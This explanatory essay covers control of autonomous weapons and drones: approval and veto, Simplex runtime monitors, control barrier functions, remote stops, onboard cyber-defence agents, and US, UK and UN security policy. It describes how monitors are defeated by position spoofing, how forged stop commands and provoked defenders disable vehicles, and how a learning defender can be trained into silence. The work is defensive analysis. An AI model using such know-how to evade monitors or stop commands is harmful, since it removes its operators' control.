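A commander can exercise control before an attack as well as during it. During the attack, a person can be in the loop, where the machine needs their *approval* to act, or on the loop, where they can *veto* its action. With *delegated authority*, the commander decides in advance where, when and against what the machine may act alone. In any other case, it must hold fire or ask a person.

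| | Approval | Veto | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody responds | The machine does not act | The machine acts | The machine acts only within the limits |
| Human time needed during an attack | Enough to make the whole decision | Enough to spot an error and stop it | None within the limits |
| Effect of a cut link | The machine is disarmed | Nobody can object | The machine keeps its authority until it expires |
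| Likely method of exploitation | Overload or deceive the person | Cause a false alarm that leaves no time to object | Cause a false alarm inside the limits, or attack from outside them |

A veto relies on people to watch a machine that is usually right and intervene within seconds when it is wrong, which Hawley says they do badly. In the 15-second example, the operator would have to notice and correct a mistake in under three seconds. If the weapon needs approval instead, it does not fire when the operator does nothing, which protects anyone it might have hit by mistake. A veto is more useful when an action unfolds slowly, for example when a drone takes five minutes to reach a target and the operator can call it back.

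Delegating authority in advance lets people make the decision while they have time to think. Before entering a dangerous strait, a ship's captain might allow the guns to fire automatically for the next two hours, in a sector that contains no airliners or friendly aircraft, at objects that approach the ship faster than 500 metres per second. Firing at a fighter returning slowly from the other direction would need human approval. Scharre describes effective control as the ability to predict what a machine will do and correct it. Tight limits make the machine's behaviour easier to predict, which makes up for some of the lost ability to correct it.

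They can also make automatic action more reasonable by raising $p$. In the Patriot illustration, there were about four false alarms from friendly aircraft and nine real attacks. If safe corridors, where the machine may not fire on its own, removed nine-tenths of those false alarms, $p$ would rise from 0.69 to about 0.96. The comparison would then favour automatic fire outside the corridors by roughly 57 to 7. This is probably why the Defense Science Board could recommend corridors and still value the system's performance against missiles.

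However, limits on the type of target are only as reliable as the machine's classification. On April 2, 2003, the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, and the false track looked like one. Limits on place and time are harder to defeat by deception because they depend less on recognition, although the machine must still know its own position. The software that enforces the limits must also keep working if the software that chooses targets fails.

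An enemy who learns the limits can exploit them, for example by sending a missile along a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft or by waiting until the captain's two hours are over. Owners can change corridors often and keep them secret, but each change has to reach every pilot and battery, and the procedures around the Tornado's base had already failed to account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

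The machine could also return to human approval when alarms suddenly become more frequent, since the enemy may be causing them. But a large real attack would cause the same rise when people are least able to keep up. The commander has to decide in advance whether it would be worse to hold fire too long or to shoot too soon. Holding fire too long may be the worse error for a ship alone at sea, and shooting too soon for a battery beside a busy air base.

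## Keeping a compromised machine within limits

The limits a commander sets in advance are of little use if an intruder can switch them off, so some part of the machine has to keep enforcing them after other parts have failed or come under enemy control. Engineers who design for this assume that some attacks will succeed. In *Set of ACR development guidelines*, a report for the Dutch research organisation TNO, Ali and Fransen (2025) call perfect security unattainable and conclude that resilience is essential.

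### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. Sha set out the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller usually performs better than a simple one, but nobody can check it completely. Simplex runs the complex controller and keeps a simple, verified one ready to take over. Sha's real-world example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

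In the reconnaissance drone, the complex controller might be a learned component that flies an efficient path between photographs. The simple controller can only brake, hover and fly slowly back towards the middle of the permitted corridor. Between the controllers and the motors is a *runtime monitor*, a simple, trusted program that checks the complex controller during operation and overrides it when a limit is near. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

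1. The complex controller proposes a command. The simple controller also computes one, so that it is always ready.
2. The monitor predicts where the drone would be at the next check, and how fast it would be moving, if it carried out the proposed command.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the drone inside the corridor from there.
4. If so, the monitor passes the proposed command to the motors. If not, it sends the simple controller's command instead.
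5. Once the drone is well inside the corridor again, the monitor can hand control back to the complex controller, perhaps after restarting it from a clean copy.

The third step matters because a monitor that waited until the drone reached the boundary would act too late. Suppose the drone flies towards the boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It then needs $20^2/(2 \times 4)$, or 50 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone covers 2 metres between checks. At 60 metres from the boundary, the drone would still have 58 metres left at the next check, so the monitor lets it continue. At 51 metres, it would have only 49 left, so the simple controller brakes at once and the drone stops about a metre short of the boundary.

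Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. This is useful for learned components, which they cannot verify fully and which may change in service. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme set out to address the problem that existing assurance methods rely on a machine not learning after deployment. A monitor does not rely on this, because it checks each command regardless of how the learned component produced it.

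Simplex was designed to protect against faults, but an intruder is harder to contain. An intruder who can write to the monitor's memory can remove the limit, so the monitor needs its own processor or isolation by a verified kernel. The intruder might also keep the processor so busy that the monitor misses its deadline. The geofence on the HACMS helicopter was a monitor of this type, and it kept working while malicious software ran on the aircraft's mission computer.

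An intruder who has compromised the complex controller can still do anything the monitor allows. He can make the drone photograph the wrong road, circle until its battery is low, or fly at the boundary repeatedly so that the simple controller keeps taking over. The owners can add an energy limit that makes the drone turn back while it can still get home, but no monitor of this kind can make it complete its mission.

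### The barrier condition

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another. A newer method changes the complex controller's commands only as much as safety requires. It uses a *control barrier function*, a quantity $h$ that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Aaron Ames and colleagues surveyed the method in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). The monitor permits only commands for which

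$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A drone that always obeys the condition satisfies

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

so if it starts inside the region, it never leaves.

For a drone approaching a straight boundary, $h$ can be the distance to the boundary in metres. If the drone's speed towards the boundary is $v$, then $dh/dt = -v$, and the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 per second, the drone may approach at up to 40 metres per second when it is 200 metres away, 20 at 100 metres and 2 at 10 metres. A drone flying towards the boundary at 20 metres per second is therefore not restricted until it is 100 metres away. If it then flies as fast as the condition allows, ten seconds later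 it is 13.5 metres from the boundary, still approaching but slowing down.

The value of $\alpha$ has to match what the drone can physically do. Following the limit $v = \alpha h$ requires braking at $\alpha v$, which is 4 metres per second squared at the start of this approach, the most the drone can manage. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the drone could keep its full speed until it was 40 metres away and would then have to brake at 10 metres per second squared. Because it needs 50 metres to stop, it would cross the boundary. The mathematics guarantees safety only if a permitted command always exists. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in flight, so its $h$ has to allow room for a turn. At 20 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the turn has a radius of about 71 metres.

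If the complex controller asks for $u_c$, the monitor sends the motors the closest command that meets the condition:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_c \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Suppose the drone is 50 metres from the boundary and the complex controller commands 20 metres per second towards it at 45 degrees. That is about 14 metres per second towards the boundary and 14 along it. The monitor reduces the speed towards the boundary to 10 and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the drone can continue photographing a road that runs beside the boundary. The Simplex design in the previous example would have interrupted the flight.

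### Why a false position defeats the guarantee

The proof is about the drone's true distance from the boundary, but the monitor has only an estimate. If a spoofer has shifted the estimated position by $e$ metres towards the middle of the corridor, the monitor computes

$$\hat{h} = h + e$$

and keeps $\hat{h}$ above zero. The true distance is then certain only to stay above $-e$, which means that the drone can be $e$ metres outside. In the earlier example of slow spoofing, $e$ reached about 600 metres in ten minutes. The monitor would work perfectly throughout, with no flaw in its code or its proof, while the drone flew 600 metres into forbidden airspace.

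An enemy can also shift the estimate in the other direction and use the safety device to push the drone where he wants it. If the estimate puts the drone outside the corridor when it is actually in the middle, the simple controller will fly it "back", away from the false position.

The usual remedy is a margin as large as the greatest position error the engineers expect. The margin has to grow when the drone stops using its satellite readings and navigates by inertial sensors alone. With the inertial error from the earlier example, the position estimate is wrong by 1 kilometre after about seven and a half minutes. If the corridor extends 1 kilometre on each side of the route, no safe space is left by then, so the drone must land, turn back or find another source of position before that point.

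The monitor should also get its position from a source that the complex controller does not use, since otherwise one false signal defeats both. Some limits do not depend on position. A timer with its own clock can end a flight after 30 minutes, a radar altimeter can enforce a minimum height, and a mechanical lock can keep a weapon from firing. These limits are cruder than a corridor, but a spoofer has fewer ways to affect them.

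### Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force has used a runtime monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on crewed fighters since 2014. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed it for the F-16. Auto GCAS continually computes the escape path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes control only when the escape path is about to meet the terrain, which is later than an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, and returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is clear.

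The developers required the system first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. They put not impeding the pilot ahead of preventing collisions because pilots switch off equipment that interferes with low flying. Pilots can use the control stick to override a recovery, or they can turn the system off.

In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive as he was regaining consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin had publicly credited the system with saving more than ten aircraft. These counts are good evidence in cases where the pilot was unconscious, since almost nothing else could have prevented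 a crash. They are weaker evidence where the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later, and they leave out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

In the F-16, the pilot takes the place of the complex controller in Simplex. The override makes sense because he can look out of the window and see that the map is wrong. In an uncrewed machine, any software flying it could use the override, including an intruder's, so the monitor's decision has to be final, or at least changeable only by someone outside the machine. Auto GCAS also needs an accurate position and map. Its saves all involved accidents, so its record doesn't show how it would perform against an enemy who falsified the position or the map.

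### What an enemy gains from each fallback mode

A monitor can keep the drone inside its corridor, but the owners must still decide what the drone should do there if it detects an attack or loses its link. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO research group's workshop, lists taking no action, returning home, terminating and self-destruction among the options. It concludes that no single option suits every case, so the owners must load their choice before each mission. An enemy can deliberately trigger any of these responses, so the owners should compare them by what the enemy would gain from each.

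| Fallback mode | What an enemy gains by triggering it | How the owners can reduce the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The mission ends, and the flight path may lead him to the crew | Fly to a meeting point away from the crew, by a varying route |
| Loiter | The drone stays in one place, where it is easier to hit, and uses up its battery | Limit the total waiting time for the whole flight |
| Land | He may capture the drone intact | Permit landing only on ground the owners' side holds |
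| Shut down | An aircraft crashes, and a ground vehicle stands still for him to collect or destroy | Reserve it for vehicles on friendly ground, or for a last resort |
| Erase data | The owners lose the photographs and perhaps the keys they need to command the drone | Erase only a key of which the owners hold a copy |

A captured machine has real value to an enemy. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (Madsen, Grov et al., 2024) reports that a Moscow research centre offered a reward to anyone who captured a THeMIS, an Estonian-made ground vehicle used in Ukraine, and delivered it to the Russian armed forces. The paper adds that an enemy can use what they learn from one vehicle in later attacks on others.

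A drone can erase its data in a way that its owners can reverse. If it encrypts its photographs, it can make them unreadable in a fraction of a second by deleting one short key. The owners keep another copy of the key at base, so they can still read the photographs if the alarm was false and the drone comes home, but an enemy who captures it cannot. The drone should delete the keys that authenticate its orders only when capture looks almost certain, because afterwards it cannot accept even a genuine order.

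Owners can also combine the modes in a sequence to limit the harm from a short disturbance. The drone might circle for 30 seconds after losing its link, then go home, and erase its data only if it has to come down in enemy territory. An enemy who jams the link briefly would delay the drone by half a minute, but doing so 20 times would use up ten minutes of a 30-minute battery. A cap on the total prevents this. For instance, after three interruptions the drone could ignore short losses of the link and continue on its route, if its owners allow it to fly without contact.

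### Remote stop commands

A remote stop lets the owners halt a machine whose failure no monitor has caught, but it also gives an enemy a ready-made way to disable the machine. Kaasen, Grov and colleagues, in *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*, demonstrated this on a THeMIS vehicle belonging to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). They activated the vehicle's emergency stop by sending false messages from inside its network. The vehicle halted immediately, and its operators could not control it until they sent a particular command to start it again.

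An enemy might also want to prevent a stop. The FFI researchers list an emergency mode that overrides the emergency stop as another possible target, though they did not attack it on the vehicle. Protecting the stop command against forgery can make it harder to send, so the owners have to weigh the risk of a forged stop against the risk of being unable to stop the machine.

Suppose three officers each hold a key. An enemy has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each key, and each officer has a 10 per cent chance of being out of reach when needed, all independently. If any one key can stop the fleet, the enemy has about a 14 per cent chance of being able to stop it, and the owners have a 0.1 per cent chance of being unable to. If a stop requires two keys, the enemy's chance falls to 0.7 per cent, but the owners' chance of failure rises to 2.8 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest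 that one key could be enough to stop a single machine, where a false stop does limited damage, and that stopping a whole fleet could require two.

A stop command also has to reach the machine, and jamming can block it. The owners can avoid this problem by making the machine need regular permission to continue. Each signed permission might last ten minutes, after which the drone stops attacking and goes home unless it has received another. In the earlier example of 200 subverted drones with four munitions each, this would cut the time to correction from two hours to at most ten minutes once the owners withheld permission. At one wrong strike every five minutes, each drone could then make two strikes instead of four, and the total would fall from 800 to 400.

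If permissions expire after ten minutes, an enemy can end the mission by jamming the drones for that long. Longer permissions make the drones more resistant to jamming, but the owners then take longer to correct a failure. Like the monitor, the software that counts down the time has to be outside the intruder's reach.

### An onboard cyber-defender

Monitors and stop commands limit what a compromised machine can do, but they do not remove the intruder. Like Hamad and Steinhorst, Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory wanted a machine to respond by itself when it cannot reach a remote security centre. He added in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army* (2018) that even soldiers beside the vehicle are unlikely to have the skills or time to help. He and his NATO colleagues therefore proposed a software agent that runs on the vehicle and defends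 it unaided.

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, adds that sophisticated malware may cut or falsify a machine's communications with a remote centre as one of its first steps. A vehicle already under attack might then look healthy to the centre. He also thinks that some attacks, such as the takeover of a car at high speed, require a response within seconds or less.

The agent has five functions. If the reconnaissance drone's camera software started sending messages to the flight computer, the agent would sense the unusual traffic and compare it with its model of the drone's normal state. It would then plan several responses, such as blocking the messages or restarting the software, and choose one based on the mission. If it had a link, it might consult other agents or the remote centre. It would carry out the response while checking the effect, then learn from the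 result. When there is no time for all this, Kott expects the agent to fall back on simple rules that pair a condition with an action.

In the workshop report, the agent decides what to do by first looking for a pattern that engineers taught it before the mission. If it finds no confident match, it can use machine learning on board, then ask a human if one is available in time, and then search a few moves ahead for an acceptable outcome. If everything else fails, it enters the fail-safe mode that its owners loaded in advance. A separate review step has to accept each proposed decision before the agent acts on it.

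Much of this remains a plan, and the workshop's participants acknowledged several difficulties. Small vehicles have little spare power or computing capacity, and realistic training data is scarce. Programs that look for unusual traffic can find new kinds of attack, but they often produce many false alarms, which human analysts have to sort through. An agent on an isolated vehicle has no analysts to help it. The agent also has to survive, because malware designed to counter a defender will try to find and destroy it first.

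### The Norwegian experiments

To define what a defender would face, Kaasen and colleagues at FFI assumed that a supplier's component in their vehicle was already hostile, and used a computer connected to the internal network to stand in for it. The vehicle, called Tor, runs on tracks, can drive itself at up to 20 kilometres per hour, and requires its crew to carry only a handheld controller. Its components communicate through the Robot Operating System, widely used software in which one component publishes messages on a named channel and others act on them.

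They listed 16 types of attack, tried several in a simulator and then ran five on Tor. Besides the false emergency stop, they applied the brakes, repeatedly switched the generator on and off, and flooded the network until the operator's video froze. They stopped the generator attack before it could damage the machinery. The network flood caused delays of up to 1.7 seconds before the connection broke, and at full speed Tor travels more than 9 metres in that time. Flooding the vehicle with the operating system's own messages had no noticeable effect, which they could not explain.

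Some of Tor's existing protections worked. The researchers had expected the motors to strain against the brakes, but the manufacturer's software ignored commands to drive while the brakes were on. But Tor was running without the security features available in the newer version of its operating system, because the researchers could not activate them in the manufacturer's software. They believed, but had not tested, that those features would do little against most of the attacks, since a trusted component would already hold the necessary keys.

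They also trained a simple detector on traffic recorded during the attacks. It missed fewer than 1 per cent of malicious packets and raised a false alarm on about 5 per cent of legitimate ones. False alarms would be far more common on a working vehicle, where almost all traffic is legitimate, than in the recordings, where about 95 per cent of packets were malicious. At 1,000 legitimate packets a second, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms a second. Kaasen and colleagues expected more realistic traffic to weaken the results considerably.

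Madsen and colleagues studied how to respond to an attack, assuming that something else had already detected it. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and learns from numerical rewards. In the simulation, an attacker switched components such as the brakes or generator on or off, and the agent had to restore them so that the vehicle reached its destination in time. The agent earned a point for each step in which the vehicle was driving and another for leaving the vehicle alone. It lost ten points for interfering when nothing was wrong.

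That penalty in effect sets a rule for when to act automatically. In the experiment the agent could see which components were switched off, but a real one would have to act on uncertain alarms. It loses about 11 points by acting needlessly rather than doing nothing, and gains about 4 by repairing a stopped vehicle one step sooner. Based on these amounts alone, it should act when it is at least roughly three-quarters certain that the attack is real. Whoever sets the rewards therefore decides how cautious the defender will be, perhaps without realising it.

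The trained agents did better than one that acted at random, but they were far from efficient. The destination was at step 800 and the time limit was 1,800 steps. With a 10 per cent chance of attack at each step, the agents averaged between 1,587 and 1,760 steps, depending on the method and the number of components. Each average covers only three runs, so the differences between methods mean little.

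The researchers then ran the agents on a real THeMIS over two days. The agents countered the attacks, which was the main aim, despite having trained only in a simple simulation. But the vehicle lurched between accelerating and braking, and some commands took effect later than in the simulator. Madsen and colleagues did not measure how well the agents fulfilled the mission on the vehicle. The lurching would matter to a wounded passenger, and seven of the THeMIS vehicles sent to Ukraine were equipped to evacuate casualties.

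### Autonomous cyber resilience in 2025 and 2026

Ali and Fransen provide a more general framework. They define *autonomous cyber resilience* as a system's ability, without direct human control, to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and accidental disruptions so that it still meets its objectives. A subsystem inside the machine repeatedly *monitors* the machine, *analyses* what it finds, *plans* a response and *executes* it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge at each step.

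To check for a corrupted component, the subsystem compares the component's current state with a stored baseline. If they differ, it isolates the component, starts its recovery and later updates the baseline. Updating the baseline is risky, though Ali and Fransen do not discuss this risk at length. An intruder who changes a component very gradually might get each small change accepted as normal, much as a spoofer can mislead a navigation filter in small steps. Freezing the baseline during a mission prevents this, but the defender will raise more false alarms as conditions change.

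Ali and Fransen argue that a fully autonomous system needs awareness, decision-making, actuation (the ability to carry out its decisions) and adaptation. They reviewed 54 systems whose developers claimed autonomy and found all four capabilities in only 46 per cent. Adaptation was often missing in safety-critical machines such as self-driving vehicles, because learning during operation might introduce unacceptable risks. Those risks are arguably a reason to doubt that full autonomy requires adaptation, since a military vehicle with a fixed, well-tested set of responses may be easier to trust than one that revises them under enemy influence.

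Recent work has gone further with networks than with vehicles. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet et al., 2026) describes a defender for company networks, including those that control industrial equipment. These networks produce records faster than language models can read them, so the defender first reduces them to short signs of intrusion. The paper warns that a language model free to take any action could seriously disrupt operations. It measures resilience by combining how far the attacker gets, the harm to critical equipment and the disruption the defender causes.

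This last part of the measure would be valuable for vehicles too. A defender that stopped every intrusion by shutting the vehicle down would score perfectly on detection and containment, but its owners would still lose the vehicle for the mission. Reports on public trials of onboard defenders in 2025 and 2026 do not appear to include comparable figures, so the short FFI test is still some of the best open evidence.

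### Provoking the defender

An enemy who can predict a defender's reactions may be able to use them to damage the vehicle. He could make harmless traffic look like an attack from the laser scanner, so that the defender disconnects the scanner and leaves the vehicle unable to detect obstacles. In a related example from Madsen and colleagues, a blinking light might be an attempt to leak data, but shutting down the computer that controls it could also stop other parts and make the vehicle crash. *Cyber Autonomy* makes the same point about a nuclear power plant, where nobody should abruptly switch off the software to repair it.

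Kott accepts that a defender may harm the machine it protects, and argues that the owners must weigh this risk against the losses if the defender does nothing. As with automatic weapons, the balance changes if an enemy can cause false alarms.

Reversible actions reduce the damage from false alarms. Suppose there are six false alarms an hour about the laser scanner. If the defender disconnects the scanner for the rest of the mission, the vehicle will lose it after ten minutes on average. If the defender instead blocks the scanner's messages for five seconds and then checks again, the vehicle loses 30 seconds of data an hour, or less than 1 per cent. The vehicle can slow down during each gap. An enemy inside the network could still trigger a new block every five seconds, so the defender needs a limit on how often it may repeat an action.

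The owners can also give the defender more authority over actions that do little harm and less over those that do a lot:

| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Possible authority |
|---|---|---|
| Record more data about a component | Almost none | The defender may always act alone |
| Block a component's messages for a few seconds | A brief loss of function | The defender may act alone, a limited number of times |
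| Restart a component | A longer loss, which may be dangerous while moving | The defender may act alone once the vehicle has stopped or a backup is working |
| Disconnect a component for the whole mission | A permanent loss of function | The defender needs independent evidence, or human approval if there is a link |
| Erase command keys or destroy the machine | The loss of the machine | The defender needs human approval, or strict conditions that its owners set in advance |

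A runtime monitor can check the defender's actions, as it can those of any other complex controller. The monitor would reject any action that disabled the brakes, the simple controller or the sensors they need. An enemy who provoked or took over the defender could then end the mission, but could not make the vehicle run out of control. Kott and colleagues similarly suggest keeping a weapon's lethal functions physically out of the agent's reach, under the control of a human or more conventional equipment.

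Restricting the defender also helps a real intruder, who will try to hide in the components that the defender may not disconnect. If the flight computer is one of them, the defender can only report the compromise and leave the monitor to limit the damage. The owners should therefore keep the list of these components short and protect them most heavily.

An enemy can provoke a defensive agent in another way if the agent keeps learning after deployment. One design in the workshop report rewards an agent for justified calls for help and penalizes it for false ones. An enemy could trigger false alarms until the agent learned to stay quiet, then attack. Freezing the agent's training before deployment, as with an image classifier, would prevent this.

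If defenders are identical, one false alarm can also set off a whole fleet. The workshop report gives the example of network gateways that all slow down when traffic rises suddenly. Each response is sensible by itself, but in an emergency the network loses capacity when its users need it most. The report recommends giving the machines different decision rules, which has much the same benefits and testing burden as running varied software across a fleet. When a link returned, the owners would also have to work out which machine had disconnected what. Kott wants a clear procedure for handing control between the agent and the remote centre so that their actions do not interfere with each other. Without one, a technician might reconnect a component that the agent had good reason to isolate, or the agent might block the technician's repair as another attack.

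## Requirements, tests and what the tests have found

An owner cannot tell from a manufacturer's description whether a runtime monitor or an onboard defender would survive an attack. Governments therefore set security requirements for autonomous weapons, and testers attack the weapons to check whether they comply. Most requirements do not specify how secure a weapon has to be, and testers have often found weapons easy to break into.

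### What the American directive requires

The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 still appears to be in force, since the Pentagon has apparently not published the rewrite due in September 2026. It requires weapons to have "appropriate" cybersecurity, safety features and anti-tamper mechanisms, which make it harder for someone who gets hold of a weapon to study or alter it. How much protection is appropriate depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". A separate clause requires the armed services to design any AI in a weapon to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

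The vagueness is probably intentional. According to Just Security, American diplomats in 2016 defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The same reasoning applies to cybersecurity, since a drone that drops leaflets needs less protection than one that drops bombs. But vague wording also lets a programme office call almost any level of protection appropriate. The directive requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it doesn't specify any.

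Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. At the second review, they must verify that the cybersecurity measures are in place and that the tests included possible enemy actions. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do supervised guns such as the Phalanx, which defend crewed ships and bases against attacks that leave little time to respond. Both kinds of weapon must still meet the security and testing requirements, but officials at that level don't check that they do.

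The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only that review, so on a plain reading the weapon must still be tested. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 has since required the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 text, by clarifying what a developer must do, also provides a road map for getting autonomous weapons approved.

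Reviewers must also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But an enemy with a stolen signing key could use a channel built for this purpose to reprogram a whole fleet quickly.

The directive leaves out cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities at the time, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed them. The rules for an onboard cyber-defender could therefore depend on the vehicle. It presumably has to pass the weapon's tests aboard an armed drone, but the directive doesn't apply to it aboard an unarmed survey boat.

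### New demands from the White House and Congress

The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule closes a route that an intruder in a manufacturer's network could use to reach every machine at once. It also prevents manufacturers from sending out an urgent repair until an official has approved it.

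The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI in national security systems, due in early October. Agencies only have to publish them "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see the standard a weapon has passed.

In the 2026 authorisation act, Congress told the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as tampering with models and attacks through suppliers. It also put financial pressure on one Army project, Next Generation Command and Control, which links commanders' data and is not a weapon. According to The Washington Times (2026), the act limits the project's continued funding by half until lawmakers receive the Army's detailed spending plans and the Pentagon shows with "high assurance" that the project is secure. Congress is unlikely to inspect code itself, but withholding money, unlike a general policy, gives a programme office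 a reason to produce evidence of security.

### British policy and the UN principle

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a policy governing the development and use of AI. It puts into practice the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, one of which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The word "demonstrably" means that a secure drone satisfies the principle only if somebody can show that it is secure.

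Project teams again have to judge how much security is enough. *Measuring Security*, a training card produced with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, advises them to consider the system's use, the consequences of failure and the likely adversary. It says that absolute security may be impossible and recommends reducing risks to "an acceptable level" without stopping the system from doing its job. The advice is sensible, but two teams could follow it and reach very different answers. Under the working definition, they would at least have to write down the adversary and the tolerated probability.

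In 2019, states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, a state that develops or acquires such weapons "should" consider safeguards that include "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". The principles are not legally binding, and a state could follow this one by considering the safeguards and rejecting them.

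Talks on stronger rules have moved slowly. The UN had called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reported in July that disagreement over definitions was one of the main obstacles. In September, Outlook India reported an agreement on the basic elements of a definition, which would help settle which weapons the rules cover but not how well a state has to protect them.

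### Whether the law of war requires secure weapons

No treaty expressly obliges a state to secure its weapons against cyberattack. The argument for such a duty relies on more general rules in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The Protocol also prohibits attacks with weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military target. If an enemy can easily redirect a drone, its owners may not be able to direct it reliably, and lawyers who ignore hacking when they review it would overestimate its reliability.

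Article 57 requires forces planning a particular attack to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing their weapons, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. A commander who knows that the enemy is spoofing satellite signals around a town, for example, would find it hard to justify using a munition that navigates only by those signals if he had another that did not depend on them.

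The argument is strongest for a known flaw with an affordable repair, and much weaker for one that nobody has found. According to the Red Cross commentary on Article 36, states are not expected to foresee every misuse, since almost any weapon can be misused. A state could reasonably argue that hijacking by an enemy is misuse. If the enemy takes over a drone and sends it into a market, the enemy has carried out that attack, and the owner has at most failed to take enough care beforehand. What counts as "feasible" also depends partly on military needs.

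These rules exist to protect people, so they hardly apply to an unarmed drone that lands beside an enemy jammer. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, though many states regard its main rules on precautions as binding on everyone. The American directive also requires its own legal reviews. States seldom publish such reviews, so an outsider can argue that a duty exists but will struggle to show that a particular state has broken it.

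### What the 2018 audit found

The best public evidence about how weapons perform under attack comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) examines the results of security tests that Pentagon teams carried out between 2012 and 2017. The teams routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested.

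Most of the attacks were simple. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

The operators often failed to recognise the attacks. When one team repeatedly restarted a system, the crew did not suspect an intrusion because the system often crashed anyway. In another test, the intrusion detector worked, but the users ignored it because its warning was always red. An autonomous machine would not get used to a warning, but its designers might well set its alarm threshold too high to avoid constant warnings.

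Programme officials told the auditors that they believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. That objection can be fair when testers start with access that an outsider would not have, but the testers also worked under limits on time and methods that a hostile state would not face. Programme offices did not always act on the findings they accepted. One programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and its officials blamed a contractor's error.

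The audit doesn't show how easily an enemy could reach these systems from outside. Olejnik, in *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, cites a French military academy's report that weapons have few points of entry and use unusual technology. He still thinks serious vulnerabilities are almost certain, and mentions a declassified Pentagon briefing from 2021 that acknowledged cybersecurity risks in a missile warning system, a guided missile and the B-2 bomber. Few of these systems were autonomous in the sense used here. The audit is therefore evidence about the software and habits that autonomous weapons inherit, but a poor guide to how often an enemy would defeat one.

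### The reviews since 2018

In a 2021 follow-up, the auditors found that three of the five weapon contracts they examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them, which explained some of the weaknesses. A contractor has little reason to pay for protection that the customer has not ordered, and adding it later usually costs more.

A more recent GAO review, published in October 2026, covered AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the review included answers from ten officials, each involved in building a different weapon or tool. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in real operations. Four said the requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service.

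Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable estimate of the whole, and some were still at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because an attack that poisons data or slowly shifts a baseline may become noticeable only once a system is in use. The directive requires a monitoring arrangement before fielding for any weapon that needs senior approval, so its developers would have to know by then how it will be monitored. But the guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The Pentagon office that teaches them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

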